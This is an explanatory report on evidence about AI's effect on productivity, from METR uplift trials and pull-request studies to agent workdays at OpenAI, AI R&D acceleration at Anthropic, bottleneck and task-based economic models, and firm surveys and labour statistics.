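The survey asked about value separately from speed because people with AI often choose different tasks. Suppose a developer uses AI to build a dashboard in 4 hours that would have taken 40 by hand, a tenfold speedup. Without AI, the developer would never have built it, perhaps because it was worth only about 6 hours of other work. The developer therefore gets about 6 hours' worth of value from 4 hours of work, a 1.5-fold gain.

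METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, avoids several of these problems by giving everyone the same task and an AI model. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. These figures count only active time, so they exclude the hours when an agent runs alone.

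The 1.8-fold speed-up is for Fable 5 relative to Opus 4.6, so it does not show how much faster people are with AI than without it. That also depends on how much Opus 4.6 helped. If people with Opus 4.6 worked 1.5 times as fast as people without AI, the total speed-up with Fable 5 would be about 2.7-fold. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down as much as the tools of early 2025 did, the total would be only about 1.5-fold. The task also suited agents because a computer could measure the result in seconds. On a report about congestion charges, where progress is harder to see, the difference between two models could be much smaller.

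### Twice as many code changes at one company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

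The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. They estimated that AI raised output 1.46-fold at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred among AI users and non-users alike. Some of it may also come from AI, for example from automated reviewers that checked everyone's code, so they put AI's total effect between about 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold.

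Even that range is less certain than it seems, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The estimated average gain after adoption is 42% with the study's basic model, but 14% and 18% with two methods designed for staggered adoption. Those two lower estimates probably understate the gain, because it grew with use. Output rose only about 12% when a developer started using AI and then increased as they used it more, so a trial lasting a few weeks would have missed most of the gain.

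Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. METR's first trial used mature projects that the developers already knew well, which may be one reason it found no benefit.

The company's developers apparently did not split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. It is weaker evidence against slow damage, such as code that works today but is hard to modify next year.

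Reviewers bore much of the cost. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total also grew, the number of pull requests on which no reviewer wrote a comment rose about fourfold. The company therefore kept up partly by having people check less. This saves work if the automated reviews are good, but if they miss problems that people would have caught, some of the harm will appear later, and the pull request count would not show it.

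The AI was fairly cheap. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. Having an experienced engineer review a pull request could easily cost more.

Open-source AI projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but weighting the results by contributor removes the gap. The review rate for a group the study calls fleet operators was below 30%, down from about 50% in early 2024.

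### Why releases grew less than coding

A merged change is only a step towards software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but raised releases, the versions that developers make available to users, by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

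The two studies are compatible. He and colleagues counted pull requests, not releases, so their company might also have released only 30% more software.

Part of the gap may come from work that AI did not speed up, such as deciding what to build, testing it with users and agreeing that it is ready. Suppose writing code used to take 36% of the time needed for a release. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the total time falls to 77% of what it was and releases rise by 30%. This is only an illustration, because the 2.8 comes from the largest increase the study found, 180%, which may not apply to the same developers as the 30% rise in releases.

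Releases may also have become larger, in which case the 30% would understate the gain. A team that puts twice as many improvements into each monthly version doubles its output without releasing more often. On the other hand, some of the additional code may never reach users. When a prototype takes an hour instead of a week, developers can try five and throw four away. That raises activity fivefold for one finished product, although the product may be better because they had a choice.

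Timing could matter too. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its pull requests, and it may take longer to develop new ways of planning and testing than to speed up coding.

Download counts are weak evidence for choosing between these explanations. If each release had become much more useful, more people should have downloaded it. But people have limited time to try new software, so downloads could stay flat even if the software improved.

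### Agent workdays at OpenAI

AI companies report heavy use of agents in their own work. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research organization was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday as of mid-August. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

The figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human research day measures running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates it as 24.8 agent hours, including sub-agents' time, for every eight hours of human work. A researcher who runs three agents for eight hours therefore adds three agent workdays. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that hours spent on failed attempts and abandoned ideas count as much as hours that lead to a result.

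The ratio can even fall when agents get faster. If OpenAI doubled its agents' speed and gave them the same work, they would run for half as long and the ratio would drop to about 1.6, although researchers would get their results sooner. The ratio also doesn't measure how much of the workday people spend supervising agents.

OpenAI's other figures suggest that supervision takes a fair amount of time. Over the six months before the report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Even in October, agents completed only about a third of tasks that long without help. High-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which questions to study and which results to pursue.

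There are also signs of real gains. Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they also had much more computing power. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with failed experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. The drop in attendance is modest evidence, but more convincing than the 3.1 figure, because it shows that agents replaced work people used to do for each other.

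Anthropic has reported an eightfold rise in code output. METR (2026) published a formula in July that can help translate such a figure into how much more a researcher achieves. It assumes that researchers always divide their time between coding and other work in the most productive way:

*U* = [*β* *g*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1))

Here *U* is the researcher's total output relative to before AI, *β* is the share of time spent coding before AI, and *g* is how many times faster coding has become. The elasticity *σ* describes how easily more code can make up for less of everything else. If it is close to zero, a project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, while a high value means a researcher can replace hard thinking with many quick experiments. Nobody knows its value for AI research.

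Researchers can produce eight times as much code without coding eight times as fast, because they may also change how much of their time they spend on it. After adjusting for this, the formula gives a gain of 2.2-fold to 2.3-fold for a researcher who used to spend 40% of the time coding, for any *σ* between 0.5 and 2. For one who spent 20% of the time coding, the gain is about 1.5-fold. The unknown elasticity has little effect on these results because a researcher who can easily replace other work with code will shift more time to coding, and so needs a smaller speed-up to produce eight times as much. These estimates assume that the additional code is as useful as the old code, but the gap between coding and releases gives reason to doubt that.

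### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

How much a company's models improve is a closer measure of its finished output than how much code it produces or how many hours its agents work. METR studied this improvement at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free AI use for the work.

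METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index, which includes unreleased Anthropic models.

| Estimate | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
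| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later improvement look too fast and the doubling partly an illusion. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the index would understate their real progress.

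A lasting speed-up is also hard to distinguish from a single jump. Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year, and one unusually good model adds another 9. Progress that year is 1.9 times the usual rate, but the next year it may fall back to 10 points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could reflect steady progress with one jump at Claude Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. If he is right, outsiders cannot test the best evidence for continuing acceleration.

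METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, the other 20% alone would have made it 1.2 times as fast, so AI's own contribution is a factor of about 1.7 (2/1.2). That factor is about 1.2 with METR's low figure of 1.3 for the total, and about 2.1 with its high figure of 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. That does not establish that AI is the cause, and METR thinks other factors played a considerable part in late 2025.

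In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic says its redactions, which cover most of the key evidence, are "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is commercially plausible, but readers must still take much of the argument on trust. METR could at least disclose where its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it acknowledges that much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

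Anthropic's public report in August said that AI's effect on its research was "not yet" a factor of 2, but the company was less sure in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

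## From faster tasks to the productivity of firms and economies

If a worker spends 30% of the week on research and writing, and an agent makes that part eight times as fast, the worker produces only about 36% more. Even a much faster agent couldn't raise the gain above 43%, because the other 70% of the week takes as long as before. The gains for the whole economy are smaller still than those for individual workers. Most of the firm surveys and official statistics available by late 2026 show little effect from AI.

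### How the rest of the job limits the gain

Count a week's work as 1, and suppose that a share *s* of it becomes *k* times as fast. The same work now takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*, so output per hour rises by a factor of

*G* = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

With *s* = 0.3 and *k* = 8, the work takes 0.7375 of a week and *G* is 1.36. As *k* grows, *s*/*k* approaches zero and *G* approaches 1/(1 − *s*), which is 1.43. Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

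Suppose the transport official spends 12 of 40 hours on research and writing. The other 28 go on asking other departments for data, meeting about what the council wants, getting a director's approval and helping the council decide. An eightfold speed-up cuts the 12 hours to 1.5, so the other 28 then make up 95% of the work. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Output per hour compared with before |
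|---|---|
| None | 1.36 |
| Research and writing take no time at all | 1.43 |
| Research and writing become 1.6 times as fast, not 8 | 1.13 |
| Research and writing are 40% of the job, not 30% | 1.54 |
| The rest of the job also takes a quarter less time | 1.78 |

The third row uses the official's speed-up from the earlier example, which counts the time spent on checking and failed drafts. An employer gains far more from widening the range of work the agent can do, or from cutting some meetings and approvals (the last two rows), than from shortening a 15-minute run to one minute.

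A firm can gain even less than its workers do. Suppose the official's team writes five reports a week, and the director has time to approve only five. If agents let the team write seven, the city still gets five and the other two wait for approval.

The formula also assumes that every report needs the same amount of everything else. If people can replace some of the other work with more research, for example by settling a disagreement with data instead of a meeting, the gain is larger. The formula that METR used for researchers' coding includes this substitution as the elasticity *σ*, which is zero when the proportions are fixed. If 30% of the work becomes eight times as fast, the gain is a factor of 1.36 at *σ* = 0, 1.54 at *σ* = 0.5 and 1.87 at *σ* = 1. With an infinitely fast agent, the gain would be 1.43 at *σ* = 0 and 2.04 at *σ* = 0.5, and it would have no limit at *σ* = 1. Much of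 the disagreement among economists about AI and growth is about the value of *σ*.

### The standard calculation for an economy

Economists usually estimate the effect on a whole economy with Hulten's theorem, which adds up the savings on individual tasks and weights each by its share of costs:

productivity gain ≈ share of all costs in affected tasks × cost saving on those tasks.

The result is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labour and capital combined. If AI affects tasks worth 10% of wages, and wages are 60% of national income, the affected tasks account for 6% of all costs. A 30% saving on them raises TFP by 1.8%. Spread over ten years, this one-time gain adds 0.18 percentage points a year to growth. The calculation assumes that people whose time AI saves find other work of the same value, and it leaves out anything new that AI makes possible.

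The economist Daron Acemoglu used this method in 2024 to estimate that AI would raise US TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) attributes the low figure to the judgments that firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks and that the measured savings come mostly from tasks that are easy for AI.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, reached a far higher figure, an extra 1.8% a year of US labour productivity growth if everyone adopted the models of 2025 within ten years. Tamkin and McCrory had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional and how long it took the user with Claude's help. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours, and its help saved about 80% of the time, or about 95% for compiling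 information from reports, the task closest to deep research. To get the figure for the whole economy, they weighted the savings by occupations' wages and by the time workers spend on each task, which Claude also estimated.

| | Acemoglu (2024) | Anthropic (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks counted | Those that firms can profitably automate within ten years | All those that appear in the Claude conversations |
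| Saving on a task | Modest, from published studies | About 80% of the time, from Claude's estimates |
| Labour's share of income | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| TFP gain over ten years | At most 0.66% | About 11% |

The labour shares are nearly the same, so almost all of the 16-fold difference comes from the first two rows. By a common estimate, about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, so Acemoglu's result is roughly equivalent to saving only 6% of labour costs across all of them. Anthropic's result would follow if AI affected roughly 11% of paid working time and saved 80% of that time. Anthropic's figure is therefore high mainly because it assumes large savings and full adoption, not because it counts a huge number of tasks.

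The 80% time saving needs the most caution. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, but Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Nobody timed the work in the conversations, and Claude could not see what users did after they closed the chat. If checking the output took another 27% of the time needed to do the task by hand, as it did in OpenAI's GDPval, the saving would fall from 80% to 53% and the gain in annual growth from 1.8 to about 0.8 percentage points. This adjustment may be too large, because Claude's estimates already include some time for reviewing.

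Anthropic adds up the savings in logarithms, which amounts to assuming *σ* = 1. A task that takes a fifth of the time therefore counts as ln 5, or 1.61, instead of 0.8. With fixed proportions, the same inputs would raise labour productivity by about 10% over the decade instead of 20%.

Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity* reports that Anthropic later lowered its estimate of the gain from 1.8 to about 1.0 points a year to allow for how often Claude fails at a task. The new figures draw on 2 million conversations. According to a summary of *Anthropic Economic Index*, harder tasks show larger speed-ups but lower success rates. The earlier estimate did not account for failures, so it exaggerated the gain most for the hardest work.

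*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses Acemoglu's kind of calculation with a much larger task-level gain. It multiplies the 19.9% of tasks that AI can affect by a productivity gain of 175.1% and a labour share of 57%, which gives about 20% over ten years. But the formula requires a cost saving, which cannot be 175%. Work that is 2.75 times as fast takes 64% less time, and using that figure gives 7%. The paper also counts every exposed task, while Acemoglu counts only those worth automating.

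Other published estimates fall between these extremes. Briggs and Kodnani expect generative AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, while Misch and colleagues expect a TFP gain of about 1.1% over five years in Europe. Aghion and Bunel, using a framework similar to Acemoglu's, get anything from 0.07 to 1.24 points of TFP growth a year, depending mostly on the inputs.

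*Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes the method for leaving out AI's effect on research. If AI speeds up research, new ideas can keep raising productivity after the one-time saving is over. The paper argues that making research more dependent on computing could by itself double productivity growth. Anthropic acknowledges the same omission in its own estimate.

### Economists who expect the slowest steps to set the pace

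Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, have worked out the bottleneck argument in most detail. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat output as a chain of tasks in which each is essential:

*Y* = (Σ *Yᵢ*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)), with *σ* < 1.

Here *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i*. If every task but one became infinitely plentiful, *Y* would equal the amount of the remaining one. Computing already illustrates this. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as pointing out that computers are about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

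Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, 87% of their TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Growth came mainly from giving machines more kinds of work, which matches the official's example, where a wider range of tasks was worth more than a faster agent.

Jones and Tonetti's model allows automation to produce ideas that lead to more automation. Even so, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These forecasts are preliminary. To find out which tasks businesses had automated in each year, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's deep research agent, a step they call heroic. If the agent consistently dated automation too early or too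 late, the error would carry over into the forecasts.

The main objection is that AI may soon take over the remaining human tasks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones and Tonetti consider, because he expects automation to come sooner than they assume. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites another 2026 model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. The dispute is more about timing than about the theory, since Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that growth would accelerate once AI had taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take such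 bottlenecks.

The bottleneck argument is persuasive for the next few years, because agents still fail at much work that requires judgment, and most of the official's 28 other hours involve people who have to agree with each other.

### Economists who expect firms to reorganize

Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued in 2017 that AI had not yet raised measured productivity because new technologies take time to spread and firms need time to learn to use them well. Computers are the usual precedent. Robert Solow remarked in the late 1980s that they were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but productivity growth picked up in the 1990s. Fernald and Ramnath linked that gain to industries where firms had reorganized production around computers.

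Reorganizing the official's job would mean reducing the 28 hours. The city could give the agent standing access to traffic data, let the official publish routine reports without approval, and hold meetings only when there is a real choice to make. Estrada (2026) reports in *The companies getting the most from AI are rethinking how work gets done* that AI has affected profits at only 37% of the companies McKinsey surveyed, and that the most successful ones are redesigning work. Economists similarly described AI use as "wide but shallow" to Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve in November, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

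But well-managed firms may be better both at redesigning work and at making money, so the McKinsey result does not show that the redesign causes the higher earnings. The argument that gains are delayed is also hard to test, because any disappointing year can be explained as too early. Some of the remainder exists for good reasons. For example, an approval that looks like a bottleneck may be where someone notices that the report compares the wrong cities.

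### When checking becomes the scarce input

Catalini, a researcher at the MIT Sloan School of Management, expects checking to limit the gains. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the argument, the cost of automating work is falling fast, while the cost of having people verify it has levelled off. The value then shifts from producing a report to vouching for it.

Even a perfect agent would give only the 4.6-fold speed-up of the earlier example if the official kept checking its work. Any further speed-up would require checking faster or skipping checks. The software company in the study by He and colleagues did some of both, using more automated reviews and fewer human ones.

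The argument fails if checking also comes to take little effort. Programs can test much of the code that agents write, and linking each claim to its supporting passage saves readers time. Agents that rarely fail also need less checking. Nobody has measured over several years how much effort it takes to check research reports, so it is still an assumption that this effort will level off. That assumption is most plausible for judgments and omissions, where a checker has to know the subject nearly as well as the author should.

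### US productivity statistics in 2026

US labour productivity outside farming, measured as output per hour, rose at an annualized rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the highest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The rise within the quarter was about 1.2%, which would amount to 4.9% if it continued at that pace for a year. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier.

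Quarterly productivity figures are noisy. In November, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported a first estimate of 3.6% for the same quarter. The later revision was 1.3 percentage points, which is more than most estimates of what AI adds in a year.

Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. This period began three years before ChatGPT came out, so the extra 0.8 points should not be credited to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects earlier causes. The staff completed most of the analysis in June, so it does not cover the strong third quarter.

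Labour's share of output fell to 52.7% in the same quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation could cause such a fall, but so could anything else that lets output grow faster than pay.

### What firms report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. US executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%.

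The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which helps explain the small effects. If AI saves a quarter of the time on a task, those 1.5 hours replace 2 hours of work, and the saving is about 1% of a 40-hour week. If it saves 80%, as in Anthropic's estimate, they replace 7.5 hours of work, and the saving is 6 hours, or 15% of the week, which should be noticeable.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 finance chiefs. When asked directly, the finance chiefs put the productivity gain from AI in 2025 at 1.8% on average. But the changes in revenue and employment they attributed to AI implied gains of only about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services, and 0.4% in most other industries.

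Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects revenue that has yet to arrive and quality improvements that sales figures don't capture. Executives may also overestimate the gain, as the developers in METR's first trial did. The finance chiefs expected the implied gains to roughly double in 2026, so the next surveys will help test these explanations. If revenue does not catch up in them, overestimation becomes the better explanation.

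Surveys disagree about AI use partly because they count different firms and different uses. McKinsey put it at 88% of organizations in 2025, while a US Census Bureau survey put it at 18% of businesses in December of that year. Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), but they have an interest in doing so.

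Taken at face value, the implied gains of 0.4% to 0.8% would be a noticeable part of the 2.4% growth over the past year. Responses to the larger survey suggest gains much closer to zero. None of this evidence separates research agents from other kinds of AI.

### Jobs and earnings

Studies of employment have found effects mainly among young workers. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated from payroll records that generative AI had cut employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations by 16% relative to other workers. They controlled for changes that affect a whole firm, so general layoffs at technology companies should not explain the result, but a slump in demand for particular occupations could.

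In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or employment as of 2024. The two results are compatible because the Danish study looked at workers and workplaces in general, and a change confined to new hires in a few occupations barely changes the average. Carollo and colleagues also find some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but little in the labour market as a whole. The finance chiefs expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026.

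### What cheap reports do to demand

When reports take less time, people order more of them. Whether the total hours spent on reports rise or fall depends on how much demand grows. In the earlier example, an agent cut the official's time per report from 8 hours to 4.95. The official's total hours fall by 21% if the city then orders 27% more reports, but rise by 62% if it orders 2.6 times as many.

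The additional reports are worth less on average than the old ones, because the city presumably asked its most important questions first. As with the developer's dashboard, counting the hours they would have taken by hand overstates the benefit. If a report was not worth 8 hours of work but is worth the 4.95 it now takes, the city gains at most about 3 hours' worth of value from it.

There is some evidence that agents lead people to ask more. Perplexity's users, for example, gave its agent new kinds of tasks. But more output does not always mean more work for the people who used to produce it. In a study that Yotzov and colleagues cite, ChatGPT lowered demand for freelance writing and translation by 20% to 50%, even though clients may well have obtained more text than before. It raised demand for machine-learning programming by 24%.

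More reports also take more time to read. If ten people each spend 19 minutes reading the official's report, that takes more than 3 hours in total, and reading 2.6 times as many reports would take over 8 hours. Some would go unread, or the readers would ask an agent to summarize them, which could introduce more errors. No study appears to have measured how many research reports organizations produce and read before and after adopting agents. The nearest evidence is from the software company that He and colleagues studied, where human review did not keep up with the additional code.

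### Fewer junior tasks to learn from

Junior analysts have traditionally learned by collecting figures, summarizing sources and writing first drafts, tasks that agents now do quickly. An analyst who has never reconciled two cities' traffic counts may not recognize when an agent has done it badly. Firms that stop giving juniors this work may later lack people who can check the agents.

The fall in young workers' employment fits this concern, as does the finance chiefs' expectation that routine clerical jobs' share of employment will fall by more than 2 percentage points over three years. But neither figure measures skill. No study seems to have followed junior researchers long enough to find out whether those who rely on agents develop worse judgment. They might even develop good judgment faster if they spend the time they save comparing more drafts and discussing them with a senior colleague.

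A firm could train its juniors by having them write some reports without an agent. But it would have to pay for the extra hours, and a competitor that skipped the training could later hire the trained analysts. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave the training to others, even if all of them will need people who can tell a good report from a bad one.
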